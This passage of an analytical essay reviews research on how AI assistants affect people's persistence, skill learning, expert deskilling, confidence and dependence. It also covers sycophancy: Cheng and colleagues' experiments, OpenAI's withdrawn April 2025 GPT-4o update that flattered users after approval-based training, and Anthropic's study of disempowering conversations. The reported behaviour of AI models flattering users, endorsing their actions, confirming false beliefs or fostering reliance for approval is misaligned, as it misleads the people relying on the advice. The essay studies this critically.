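The most direct evidence on giving up comes from *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026), which reports three randomised experiments with 1,222 people in the United States. In the first, 354 people worked on fraction problems such as (7/8 − 1/2) × 5/6. One group had GPT-5 in a sidebar for the first 12 problems. The researchers had given GPT-5 each problem and its solution, so a participant could type "answer?" and copy the reply. The researchers then removed the AI without warning, and both groups had to solve the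 same three problems alone.

Participants earned the same amount regardless of how many problems they solved, and they could skip any problem with a click. Wrong answers carried no penalty, so skipping only saved them effort. Liu and colleagues therefore treat skipping as a measure of persistence. On the last three problems, people who had used the AI solved 57 percent and skipped 20 percent, while the control group solved 74 percent and skipped 11 percent.

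But the two groups may no longer have been comparable. To exclude people who couldn't do fractions, the researchers dropped anyone who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, and people with the AI could pass this screen by copying its answers. Together with an attention check, this removed 43 of the 163 people in the control group but only 6 of the 191 with AI. If both groups started with the same share of weak or inattentive participants, about 44 people remained in the AI group who would have been dropped from the control group. If those 44 got all of the last three problems wrong, the rest of the AI group must have solved about 75 percent, and the gap disappears. If they solved a fifth of the problems, the rest solved about 69 percent, which leaves a gap of 5 points instead of 17.

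Liu and colleagues acknowledge this flaw and designed the second experiment, with 667 people, to remove it. Everyone first attempted three easy fraction problems without help, and the researchers dropped those who solved none. This time they excluded similar shares of the two groups, 11.7 percent with AI and 12.9 percent without. They also gave the control group a sidebar of worked examples and removed it when they removed the other group's AI.

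The gap shrank to 6 points, with 71 percent solved after using AI and 77 percent without it, but was still statistically significant (*p* = 0.019). It was about as large among people who had solved all three easy fractions. The difference in skipping, 10 percent against 7, was not significant (*p* = 0.239). The better-designed fractions experiment therefore supports the claim that people do worse alone after using AI, but does not settle whether they give up more.

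Liu and colleagues suggest that the average hides differences in how people used the AI:

| Use of the AI | People | Solved (%) | Skipped (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly for answers | 189 | 65 | 13 |
| For hints or clarification | 82 | 76 | 5 |
| Not used | 37 | 89 | 7 |
| Control group | 277 | 77 | 7 |

People chose for themselves how to use the AI, so the differences between these groups don't establish that taking answers does harm and taking hints doesn't. Those who ignored the AI solved 12 points more than the control group, even though both groups worked alone. They were probably more able or more motivated, and the people who asked for answers may have been less motivated to begin with. The groups had done about equally well on the three easy fraction problems at the start, but those problems couldn't reveal such differences.

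The researchers counted a skipped problem as unsolved, so the solve rates reflect both ability and effort. People who had used AI also made more mistakes on the problems they tried. They solved 71 percent of these in the first experiment and 79 percent in the second, compared with 83 percent for the control group in both.

Lack of practice could explain those mistakes. The control group had just worked through 11 or 12 problems, while many people with AI had copied the answers. In the second experiment, those who took answers did 11 points worse at the end than on the easy fractions at the beginning, but most of the final problems were harder. They may have been as good at fractions as when they arrived and done worse only because they faced harder problems without practice, which would be closer to Sam's problem than to forgetting.

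The third experiment is better evidence of reduced effort. Its 201 participants got five reading comprehension questions, with or without AI, and then three more without it. People who had used AI answered 76 percent of the last three correctly and skipped 8 percent, compared with 89 and 1 percent for the control group. Both differences were significant. The skips included answers given in under five seconds, too fast to have read the text. Five questions can't teach an adult much about reading, so lack of practice is a less convincing explanation here than it is for fractions. But only 168 people remained after exclusions, and the AI group skipped only about 20 questions, compared with two or three in the control group.

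Liu and colleagues propose two reasons why people might give up sooner. Getting answers in seconds may change their sense of how long a problem should take, so that working alone feels harder than it used to. This effect would reinforce itself, since each request for help makes the next unaided attempt less appealing. People may also never find out what they can do alone. The experiments tested neither explanation, and people may simply have been annoyed, since they had lost a very capable helper without warning and had nothing to gain by carrying on. In Shaw and Nave's puzzles, people did much better unaided when they received payment and feedback, so a tenant waiting at the desk might be enough to keep Ruth going.

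All three experiments lasted about 15 minutes and tested people immediately afterwards. Nobody knows whether the effect would have lasted until the next morning or would grow with daily use.

### Learning with an AI that can do the work

Sam will use the assistant for months while he is supposed to be learning his job. The closest large experiment to his situation took place in secondary schools. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) studied nearly 1,000 mathematics students in Turkey. According to Knowledge at Wharton, one group practised with GPT Base, a chat interface similar to ChatGPT, and another with GPT Tutor, which had input from teachers and was designed to give students hints instead of the answer. A third group had only traditional resources such as textbooks.

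According to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*, students with GPT Base, the unrestricted version, scored 48 percent higher than the control group in practice, and those with GPT Tutor 127 percent higher. In an exam without AI, the GPT Base group scored 17 percent lower than the control group, while the GPT Tutor group did about as well. Bastani and colleagues attribute the lower score to students using GPT Base as a "crutch".

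The tutor prevented the harm and more than doubled students' practice scores, but those students didn't learn measurably more than students who used textbooks. A teacher who saw only the practice scores would have thought both AI groups were far ahead.

Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, studied adults learning a tool they might need at work. They paid 52 programmers a flat $150 to complete two short tasks as fast as they could with Trio, a programming library new to all of them. Half had an AI assistant, based on the now outdated GPT-4o, that could write the whole solution, but they were not significantly faster than the rest. Everyone then took a quiz without AI. The AI group averaged 50 percent and the other group 67 percent (InfoQ, 2026).

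The gap was largest on questions about debugging (finding and fixing errors in code). Programmers without AI had run into more errors during the tasks and had to fix them, and Shen and Tamkin think this is how they learned. If the same applies to Sam, he loses practice at recognising mistakes when an assistant keeps him from making them, and he needs that skill to check its work.

Shen and Tamkin watched screen recordings to see how people used the AI. Four people who had it write everything averaged 39 percent on the quiz. Another four, who kept asking it to fix or verify their code, took the longest and scored the lowest, averaging 24 percent. Seven people who asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves averaged 65 percent, close to the group without AI. Two people had the AI write the code and then questioned it until they understood, and they averaged 86 percent. These groups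 are tiny, and as in the fractions experiment, people chose their own approach.

Some people were also reluctant to work without AI. In Shen and Tamkin's first pilot study, 35 percent of the participants who were supposed to work alone used AI anyway. In the next pilot, about a quarter of participants broke the rule despite stricter warnings. The researchers then switched to another recruitment platform and checked the recordings. Liu and colleagues mostly just asked people not to use AI, so some cheating may have made their comparisons less clear.

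The software engineer Sean Goedecke, in *How does AI impact skill formation?*, accepts that people learn less when an AI writes their code, but he questions what follows from that. He points out that half of the AI group spent most of their time retyping the AI's code by hand, and that the rest were 25 percent faster than the people without AI. Someone who learns less from each task might make up for it by doing more tasks. A programmer who learns three quarters as much from each file would need to work on a third more files to learn the same amount. This works only if there is something new to learn from the extra files, and Goedecke suspects that nothing replaces working through the material slowly.

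The effect may also depend on what a person already knows. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (Yao, 2026) describes a three-month experiment by Autor and colleagues with practising patent lawyers. The lawyers wrote better drafts with AI. When they later worked without it, senior lawyers who had used AI did better than the control group. Junior lawyers who had used it did about the same as the control group on average, but their scores were more often either good or poor. Autor and colleagues interpret this as AI speeding up learning for some juniors and replacing it for others. An average effect of about zero can therefore hide harm to some people.

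The much-discussed *Your Brain on ChatGPT* (2025) adds little to this evidence. Kosmyna and colleagues studied people writing essays with AI and warned of an accumulating "cognitive debt", but Liu and colleagues list the study among those limited by small samples. Goedecke compares it with Shen and Tamkin's paper, which he says people wrongly treat as proof that AI makes its users slower and dumber.

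### Experienced doctors

Studies of students and people new to a tool can't show whether AI makes experts lose skills they already have. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to check the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI systems can mark suspicious spots on the screen during the examination.

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, followed 19 doctors at four Polish clinics, who had an average of nearly 28 years' experience. From late 2021 the clinics used AI on some days and not on others. In the three months before the AI arrived, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 percent of patients. In the three months after they had got used to it, they found at least one in 22.4 percent of patients examined without it. The difference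 remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex. The doctors found advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, about as often as before.

This was a before-and-after comparison, and other things changed at the same time. The clinics did 1,382 colonoscopies in the second period, up from 795, mainly because Poland had suspended its screening programme and they could take more patients from the waiting list. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), suggests that the heavier workload could have lowered detection. The fall was also largest at the two clinics that had started with the highest rates, according to Budzyń and colleagues, and unusually high rates tend to drop back towards the average anyway.

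Even with the AI switched on, the doctors found adenomas in 25.3 percent of patients, which was below their earlier rate without it, though not significantly so after adjustment. Perhaps they had become so much less attentive that the AI couldn't make up for it. Or perhaps the change in patients or workload lowered detection on all days, in which case AI caused only part of the six-point fall. Budzyń and colleagues favour an explanation based on the AI, and suggest that earlier trials may have overestimated its benefit by comparing it with doctors whose unaided performance had already declined.

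Even if the AI did cause the fall, the doctors may have kept their skills. Osmani doubts that someone with 27 years' experience could lose a skill in three months, and thinks the doctors may have changed their habits instead. Budzyń and colleagues similarly suggest that people used to AI support become less motivated and less focused when it is off. They cite an experiment in which people's eyes moved less during colonoscopy when AI was helping. On this view, the doctors could still recognise an adenoma but searched less thoroughly, which is closer to giving up early than to forgetting.

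If habit was the cause, the effect might fade once the AI was gone for good. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) reports a Norwegian trial that fits this idea. Thirteen doctors performed 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it, and after the researchers took it away. The researchers measured the share of patients in whom the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

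| Doctors | Before AI (%) | With AI (%) | After AI (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced (6) | 28.3 | 26.7 | 27.2 |
| Inexperienced (7) | 31.9 | 39.5 | 36.3 |

Neither group did significantly worse after using the AI than before. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish effect may be temporary, since the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days. But the trial could have missed a moderate decline. For the experienced doctors, the uncertainty range includes a fall from 28 to roughly 23 percent. The AI also didn't help them while they had it, so they may never have come to depend on it. The inexperienced doctors had nearly two years to improve through ordinary practice, which could hide some harm from the AI, and some of them did very few examinations in the last phase.

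Few other researchers have tested this. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, found only one study, the Polish one, with direct evidence about skill after exposure to AI. Pedersen and colleagues mention another, by Okumura and colleagues, in which detection without AI did not decline over three years, but caution that doctors also learn a good deal in that time. So far, the evidence that AI makes experts forget a skill is much weaker than the evidence that it can stop beginners from learning one.

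### Confidence and ownership

In the experiments by Shaw and Nave and by Marcoccia and colleagues, people with access to AI were more confident in their answers, even when the answers were wrong. But people's confidence in their own ability could fall at the same time. By winter, Ruth may be more confident that her letters are good but less confident that she could write one herself.

Sarah Baldeo, a doctoral researcher at Middlesex University, studied the second kind of confidence. Wilkins reports in *Study Finds AI Use Eats Away at Users’ Confidence* that Baldeo (2026) found people who relied heavily on AI were more likely to say it was thinking for them and seemed less confident in their own ideas. Those who edited, questioned or discarded its output felt more confident and had a stronger sense that the result was theirs.

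A correlation can't establish the claim in Wilkins's headline that AI use erodes confidence. People who doubt themselves have more reason to rely on AI, and people who edit its output may do so because they know the subject well. The same question applies to a survey of 1,943 American workers by Kim and colleagues, which Yao cites. Workers who said that AI complemented their effort reported working harder after it arrived, while those who said it replaced their effort did not. But enthusiastic workers may be more likely to describe AI as a complement.

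Baldeo told a reporter that the effects depend on how people interact with AI, not on the tool itself. But what a tool lets people do affects how they use it. The tool did matter in Bastani and colleagues' experiment, where students with GPT Base got different exam results from students with GPT Tutor.

If low confidence leads people to rely on AI, and relying on it lowers their confidence further, the two would reinforce each other even if people lost no skill. Ruth could still be able to handle the tenant at her desk but not believe she can. To test this, researchers would have to assign people at random to edit the AI's work or accept it, and measure their confidence before and after.

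### When people learn from machines

Chess players have trained with computers for decades. Yao reports that Gaessler and Piezunka (2023) found that this training raised players' ratings by about 11 points a year. Most of the gains went to lower-rated players, and those at world-champion level did not improve. The computer took the place of an opponent, so players still had to choose their own moves. They also knew they would have to play without it, because competitions ban computers. Ruth's assistant takes over the part of the job that would have given her practice, and she is tested without it only during the occasional outage.

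Workers can also learn from an assistant they use on the job. Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2025) studied an AI assistant in a call centre. Yao notes that when it went down, workers who had been using it still handled chats faster than they had before they got it, so they had evidently not become helpless. This is the closest real case to Ruth's outage, and the result was the opposite of what the chain predicts. However, some of the improvement may have come from ordinary experience, and speed is weak evidence of whether the workers could handle an unusual complaint.

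One possible reason is that call-centre workers still talk to the customer themselves. Many times a day, they see a good reply, use it and find out how the customer reacts. By contrast, Shen and Tamkin report that in a study by Wiles and colleagues, AI enabled consultants with no technical background to do data science, but they could no longer do it when they lost access to the AI. Wiles and colleagues compared the AI to an "exoskeleton".

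The results for trainee doctors are mixed. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) reports that doctors who first trained with AI did better on quality measures in their later colonoscopies, but the study was retrospective and included only six doctors. In the Norwegian trial, the inexperienced doctors found more polyps while they had the AI, but kept no significant advantage afterwards.

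Yao looked for both effects among 10,419 users of Codeforces, a website for competitive programming, from 2018 to 2025. He couldn't see who used AI, so he relied on signs of it in their practice records, such as solving more problems at the first attempt and making fewer quick corrections. Among ordinary users, those whose records showed more of these signs improved more slowly after ChatGPT's release. Each standard deviation increase in the signs was associated with gaining about 18 fewer rating points, or 6 percent of the average gain. Among users who had also qualified for elite contests that ban AI, he found no significant relationship. In one of those contests, recent entrants whose records had shifted more towards the AI pattern tended to be on teams with higher scores, though this narrowly missed statistical significance (*p* = 0.055).

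Yao suggests that some people use AI to replace practice and others use it to practise better, and that contests without AI select the second group. That is plausible, but programmers also solve more problems at the first attempt as they get better, which could explain the result among contestants even if AI played no part. The shift in practice records also didn't coincide neatly with the release of either GitHub Copilot, an early AI coding assistant, or ChatGPT.

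Earlier tools often took away one skill and made room for another. Shen and Tamkin give the example of accounting software, which let professionals stop doing raw calculations and look for better bookkeeping and tax strategies. Ruth might likewise become worse at drafting letters and better at negotiating with tenants. She and her employer would probably both be glad of the exchange.

The exchange works less well if the new skill depends on the old one. Liu and colleagues argue that although a calculator can do fractions, children who never master them will struggle with algebra. Experienced workers can also keep a skill while beginners lose the chance to learn it. In a study of robotic surgery by Beane (2019), which Yao describes, the expert at the console no longer needed much help from trainees, so trainees could no longer learn in the usual way by assisting, though some found other ways.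 Ruth may be able to supervise the assistant for years using what she learned before it arrived, but Sam can't rely on that.

### Studies that are still missing

Most of the experiments on learning lasted between 15 minutes and a few months. Yao's data cover eight years, but he had to guess who was using AI. The Norwegian trial ran for more than three years in total, but it involved 13 doctors doing one specialised task. None of these studies randomly assigned people to use a general assistant for several years and then tested what they could do without it.

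There is also very little evidence about recovery. Researchers could test Ruth on the day she loses the assistant, and again after two and six weeks of working through files herself. If she were back to normal in two weeks, she would have lost little more than a habit, but if she improved as slowly as a beginner, she would have lost the skill. Liu and colleagues stopped after three problems, so their participants had no time to get used to working alone again. The speed of recovery makes a large difference in a formal model of growing reliance, because it determines how easily people can reverse that reliance.

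The largest gap in these studies is that none of them measured initiative, because somebody else had always decided what the task was. Liu and colleagues used the button to record whether people gave up on a fraction problem they had been told to solve. Persistence of that kind is only part of what Ruth finds difficult when the service is down, because she has to decide which facts matter and what she wants to achieve before she has a problem to solve or skip. A researcher could measure initiative by giving people a tenant's file with no question attached and recording how long they take to start, what aim they settle on and whether they pursue it without prompting.

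## Comfort, approval and dependence

Each step toward relying on the assistant brings Ruth some relief. If it made her unhappy, she would probably stop. In spring it spares her the effort of finding the right tone for a difficult letter. In summer its list of options eases her worry that she might have overlooked something. By winter, when a tenant shouts at her over a refused plan, she can tell herself that the refusal wasn't really her idea. That makes the conflict easier to bear, and she feels less to blame, although her employer would still hold her responsible.

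The relief of leaving a decision to AI is immediate, but the loss of practice may not show until an outage months later. Krook imagines a far more capable AI winning people over by offering them a rest from the fatigue of making decisions. He thinks people already give up freedom for convenience too readily, though he gives more argument than evidence for this. When people worked on Shaw and Nave's puzzles, having a chatbot made them more confident, which is some evidence that AI also relieves doubt.

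Relief is also a real benefit. People hire accountants partly to stop worrying about tax. But the most comforting advice is not always the most useful, and an assistant trained on users' approval may give more of the comforting kind.

### Advice that takes the user's side

Suppose Ruth criticises Sam's work in front of a tenant, and they quarrel. That evening she asks the assistant whether she was wrong, hoping to hear that she wasn't. *Sycophancy* is an AI's tendency to say what pleases the user at the expense of accuracy or the user's interest. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) studies a form it calls *social sycophancy*, in which the AI endorses the user's actions, views or self-image. An AI can do this even while disagreeing with the user. If Ruth says she thinks she did something wrong and the assistant replies,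 "You did what's right for you", it contradicts her but endorses what she did.

The researchers compared 11 AI models with people replying to the same requests for advice. On general questions, people endorsed the user's action 39 percent of the time. The models' rate was 48 percent higher, which appears to mean 48 percentage points, or about 87 percent of the time. These figures cover only replies that clearly took a side, which a typical model did on fewer than a third of the questions.

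The Decoder, a technology news site, describes one case in which someone asked whether it was all right to hang rubbish on a tree in a park that had no bins. The top human reply said that visitors are supposed to take their rubbish home. GPT-4o praised the person's intention to clean up and called the lack of bins unfortunate.

Cheng and colleagues also tested the models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. They chose posts that the forum had condemned, so the human verdicts sided with the poster in 0 percent of cases by design. The models sided with the poster in 51 percent, but a model answering at random would have done so about half the time. The general questions are therefore better evidence that the models favoured the user. All of the models date from 2025 or earlier, so current rates may differ.

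Three preregistered experiments tested the effect on people. In the first two, participants imagined themselves in a conflict and read a reply that either approved or disapproved of what they had done. In the third, they discussed a real conflict of their own with an AI for eight turns. The table shows how much approval, compared with disapproval, changed their responses on seven-point scales.

| Experiment | People | Feeling in the right | Willingness to make amends |
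|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, warm or neutral style | 804 | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| Imagined conflict, reply labelled human or AI | 801 | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Own conflict, live chat | 800 | +1.04 | −0.49 |

When participants wrote to the other person in the conflict, 50 percent of those who had received approval apologised or admitted fault, compared with 75 percent of the rest. The approving replies mentioned the other person's point of view less often, which may partly explain the difference. Ruth, for example, would read a lot about the pressure she was under and little about Sam's embarrassment. A warm tone made no difference to participants' judgments. People trusted a reply less if they thought an AI had written it, but it influenced them just as much.

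Participants rated the quality of the approving replies 9 to 15 percent higher. After the live chat, they rated themselves 13 percent more likely to use the AI again for similar questions. The paper's title calls this stated intention "dependence", but the intention shows that people liked the AI, not that they had come to need it.

The experiments had no neutral condition. In their preprint, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) report telling the disapproving AI to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". The live chat therefore compared an approving AI with a harshly disapproving one, and since the conflicts were deliberately ambiguous, the disapproving AI may have been wrong as often as the approving one. The researchers say readers often took neutral replies as approval, which made a middle condition hard to design. The results show that the AI's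 verdict influences people and that they prefer a favourable one, but not how far ordinary flattery influences someone who would otherwise have asked nobody.

### How approval gets into training

Training can make an assistant flatter its users even if nobody wants it to. In an account quoted by Willison (2025), OpenAI describes starting with a pre-trained model and fine-tuning it on examples of ideal responses. Developers then typically use *reward signals*, scores that make some kinds of reply more likely. If one of these scores reflects what users like, and users like hearing that they are right, training will favour replies that tell them so.

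How much this matters depends on the weight that approval gets compared with everything else. Suppose a candid reply to Ruth about the quarrel scores 8 for quality and 6 for approval, while a flattering one scores 5 and 9. With a weight *w* on approval, the total is

score = (1 − *w*) × quality + *w* × approval

The candid reply scores higher at *w* = 0.2, by 7.6 to 5.8, but the flattering one scores higher at *w* = 0.6, by 7.4 to 6.8. The developer may still value quality, and may have raised the weight only to make the assistant more pleasant.

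On 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. The company began withdrawing the update three days after releasing it. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week at the time.

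Futurism's *Flattening Flattery* quotes OpenAI's explanation that it had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI said this signal is often useful because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but that the changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The Decoder reports that ChatGPT's memory feature strengthened the effect.

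OpenAI's testers looked at the update's tone and style but had no explicit instructions about sycophancy, according to *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, an article on the episode. Some thought the model seemed slightly "off", but the company released it after good results in A/B tests, which compare how users react to different versions. Those tests measured users' approval, which OpenAI had also used to train the update, so they were unlikely to catch a fault that this training had helped to cause.

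Measures of how often people return could have a similar effect. One version of Ruth's assistant might teach her to work out a repayment plan, while another just writes it for her. After a few months, she might ask the first for help five times a week and the second twenty times. A company that keeps whichever version gets more use will choose the second, even if everyone there would prefer her to be independent. This is an inference about incentives, not a documented case. Cheng and colleagues similarly argue that developers have little reason to curb flattery because it encourages people to keep using a product.

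The withdrawal of the update shows that companies also have reasons to avoid flattery. The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025) reports OpenAI's conclusion that too much weight on immediate approval left users dissatisfied over time. Scandals and lawsuits also cost companies money. Constellation Research's *OpenAI delivers postmortem on GPT-4o's sycophancy* quotes OpenAI's acknowledgement that people had begun using ChatGPT for "deeply personal advice" and that the company had a responsibility to adjust. But users complained about this update because the flattery was obvious. People don't complain about advice they consider fair, and participants in Cheng and colleagues' experiments often described the flattering AI as "objective" or "fair".

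### Signs of disempowerment in 1.5 million conversations

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), the largest study of how this looks in practice, analysed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude from one week in December 2025. Two of the four researchers were at Anthropic. The researchers call a person *situationally disempowered* to the extent that the person has inaccurate beliefs, makes value judgments that aren't authentically their own, or acts against their own values.

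Ruth could suffer any of these without the others. The assistant might convince her that a tenant is hiding income when he isn't. She might know the facts but absorb the assistant's view that rent matters more than keeping a family housed. Or she might keep her own view but, in a hurry, send a letter harsher than she would want.

Comfort, approval and dependence differ from a lasting fall in people's ability to steer their lives. Sharma and colleagues' definition covers what happens in a particular situation, and someone can meet it without losing any ability. Losing a skill counts as such a fall only if the person needed the skill to see the world accurately or to judge and act by their own values. Deference doesn't count in itself, since a person may defer to good advice for reasons of their own.

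A transcript rarely reveals a person's values, so the researchers mostly measured *potential*: whether a conversation could lead to one of the three distortions. They compare this to a doctor, who controls a patient's access to medicines and much of what the patient knows about the illness. That gives the doctor the potential to disempower the patient, but whether it happens depends on what the doctor does. The researchers used four levels of severity, the lowest being none:

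| Potential distortion | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | AI leaves a minor error uncorrected | AI supports questionable beliefs | AI confirms delusions or invents information |
| Value judgments | User occasionally asks its opinion on values | User regularly relies on it to judge right and wrong | User systematically hands over moral judgment |
| Actions | User asks for direction on minor decisions | User hands over some significant decisions | User hands over many decisions in different areas of life |

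One Claude model filtered out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and a stronger one rated the rest on a four-level scale. More than 95 percent of the stronger model's ratings were within one level of a human's. This is a lenient test, because the model could rate a conversation as moderate when a person rated it as mild and still pass.

Severe potential to distort beliefs appeared in about one in 1,300 conversations (0.076 percent). Severe potential to distort value judgments or actions was rarer, though each kind appeared in more than one conversation in 10,000. Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in about 8 percent of conversations on relationships and lifestyle, about 5 percent of those on health or on society and culture, and less than 1 percent of those on software development, which made up about 40 percent of all use.

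Sharma and colleagues point out that if a service had 100 million conversations a day, about 76,000 of them would have severe potential to distort beliefs. That assumes the service's users and replies resemble Claude's, and the researchers expect rates to differ a good deal between companies.

#### Scripts and masters

The most common route to distorted action was *complete scripting*. In one group of conversations, people repeatedly asked what to say to someone they were romantically interested in. The AI gave them the exact words and emojis, and told them how many hours to wait before sending. The users replied with something like "perfect" and came back for the next message, sometimes over more than a hundred exchanges. They appeared to use the messages word for word, although a transcript isn't proof of what someone sent.

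This is like Ruth's winter routine, but in a romance. A letter about arrears can serve its purpose no matter who writes it, but a love letter is supposed to tell the recipient about the sender. The recipient is getting to know someone who may not be able to talk like that in person.

Less often, people treated the AI as an authority. Some called it "Master" or "guru", asked permission for everyday decisions, and wrote things like "you know better than me", but more often they cast it as an expert or mentor, which can be harmless. The software also flagged people who made the AI call *them* master, and some of the other cases it flagged were role-play or joking comments in computer code. The examples are therefore poor evidence of how often people really submit to an AI.

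The category closest to the chain is *reliance and dependency*. In the severe cases, people consulted the AI before almost everything they did and worried about reaching their message limit. One asked, "should I shower or eat first". The researchers count reliance as an *amplifying factor*, a condition that may make disempowerment more likely without being a form of it. Conversations with more signs of reliance showed more potential for distortion.

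#### What the researchers observed

Actual disempowerment was harder to find. The researchers looked for signs such as regret or actions people took because of a false belief. They found distorted beliefs in 0.048 percent of conversations (roughly 720) and distorted actions in 0.018 percent (roughly 270). They found no distorted value judgments.

Some people sent a message the AI drafted and immediately regretted it, writing "it wasn't me" or "I should have listened to my own intuition". Others came to believe in conspiracies against them and ended relationships or confronted people as a result. Most of this second group showed no regret, because they still held the belief.

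Sharma and colleagues think these figures are probably too low, since people who regret following advice may never return to tell the AI. But distorted actions are so rare that even a few false positives could inflate the figures. If the software wrongly flagged one conversation in 10,000, those errors would account for more than half of the distorted actions it counted. Someone whose message led to a rejection may also regret being rejected more than not using their own words.

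#### Ratings, and a rise over time

The researchers also studied more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average, as did those in which people had actually adopted false beliefs. Ratings were well below average when people had acted on the AI's words and showed signs of regret. People apparently give harmful advice lower ratings if they notice the harm, but it is hard for them to notice that their own beliefs are false.

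This doesn't establish that people prefer being disempowered. Each rating covers a whole conversation, and nobody knows how the same person would have rated a more careful reply. Sharma and colleagues also tested a *preference model*, the kind of model developers use to score replies during training. It had been trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. On 360 artificial prompts designed to invite disempowering replies, choosing the replies it scored highest did not much change how common disempowering replies were. Training of this kind may not cause the problem, but it doesn't seem to correct it.

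In the rated conversations, moderate and severe potential became more common over the year, rising sharply around June 2025. Anthropic had released Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 shortly before, but the new models can't fully explain the increase because it was spread over months. A shift towards personal topics can't fully explain it either, because the rates also rose within those topics.

A change in who gives feedback could produce the same pattern. Suppose 1,000 people rate a conversation each month, 600 because the AI failed at a basic task and 40 after a conversation with potential for disempowerment. If a better model cuts the 600 complaints to 200, the other 40 ratings rise from 4 percent of the total to 6.7 percent, even though their number hasn't changed. People may also have become more willing to confide in an AI. The researchers could not determine the cause.

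### Does heavy use cause dependence?

Most of these findings come from a single point in time, so they can't show whether people become more dependent over time. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a four-week trial by the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI in which 981 people agreed to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. The researchers randomly assigned them to text, a neutral voice or an emotionally engaging voice, and to personal topics, impersonal topics or topics of their own choice.

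At the end of the trial, people who had spent more time with the chatbot were lonelier, saw less of other people and were more *emotionally dependent* on it, meaning they felt they needed it and were distressed without it. These differences remained after the researchers adjusted for people's starting scores. But the researchers didn't assign how much time people spent with it, so loneliness or dependence may have led to heavy use instead of resulting from it.

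Adjusting for starting scores doesn't solve this. A man whose partner leaves him in the second week may become lonelier and talk to the chatbot more, even if the chatbot has no effect on him. Other results suggest that some people were prone to dependence from the start. Participants who had used companion chatbots before the trial were more dependent at the end, and early dependence strongly predicted later dependence.

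The random assignments are better evidence of cause and effect. People assigned the engaging voice used the chatbot for an average of 6.2 minutes a day, compared with 4.4 for those assigned text, so design affects usage. Among people who spent the same amount of time with the chatbot, those with either voice were *less* dependent than those with text, though this advantage faded among heavier users. This comparison is imperfect because the voices also changed how long people used the chatbot.

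Personal conversations left people slightly lonelier than conversations on topics they chose, but less dependent. Among heavier users, discussing impersonal topics was associated with greater dependence. If that result holds up, people who don't treat a chatbot as a friend could also become emotionally dependent on it, including somebody like Ruth, who uses hers for work.

On average, people became slightly less lonely over the four weeks and socialised slightly less. Since everyone used the chatbot, Fang and colleagues can't rule out that the season or the holidays caused both changes. The average user spent only 5.3 minutes a day on the chatbot, barely more than the task required, and dependence was low to begin with (1.45 on a scale from 1 to 5). The trial therefore provides little evidence about people who choose to talk to a chatbot for hours.

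Heavy use and dependence may well cause each other. Fang and colleagues cite research that found loneliness to be both a cause and an effect of problematic internet use. A lonely person might talk to a chatbot in the evenings, see friends less often, and be lonelier the next month. To measure the chatbot's part in this, researchers could recruit heavy users and randomly assign half of them to spend less time with it. If that half became less dependent and saw more of other people than the other half did, the time spent with the chatbot would have been causing some of the harm.

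### People with nobody else to ask

Some people turn to an AI because they have few alternatives. Sharma and colleagues found signs of severe vulnerability, such as an acute crisis or a threat to someone's safety, in about one conversation in 300. Among conversations with moderate or severe reliance, about a quarter involved people whose human support had collapsed. Most of the rest involved people who had some support, but with gaps. One person had given up on therapy that "never fixed it for six years".

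Someone in that position may have nobody else to ask at two in the morning. Sharma and colleagues argue that in an acute crisis, keeping the person safe should come before protecting their independence, and that insisting on independence could do harm. Telling a frightened woman to clarify her values before leaving a violent partner would be worse than telling her where she can go.

Chatbots also seem to help some people. Fang and colleagues cite earlier studies in which chatbots reduced loneliness, at least in the short term, and even played a part in preventing suicide. In their own trial, about 23 percent of ordinary text replies reminded users of the value of human relationships, and about 15 percent suggested a social activity. The evidence for lasting benefit is weaker. Luettgau and colleagues found no discernible long-term gain in well-being, and Sharma and colleagues cite a trial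 by Kirk and colleagues with the same result.

Time spent is also a poor measure of harm. Fang and colleagues mention research finding that deeply involved video game players fared better than lonely people who played casually. Two widowers might each talk to a chatbot for an hour every evening. One uses it to rehearse what he will say at a choir he has just joined, while the other has stopped returning his daughter's calls. A company that looked only at how long they talked or how they rated the chatbot could not tell them apart.

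## A formal model of growing reliance

A company may reward its assistant for users' approval without wanting anyone to depend on it. Whether the assistant then has a reason to encourage reliance depends on how much approval it would lose now and gain later by doing so. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (Oberman, 2026) analyzes this tradeoff for one person and one adviser that can only talk.

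### How reliance grows and fades

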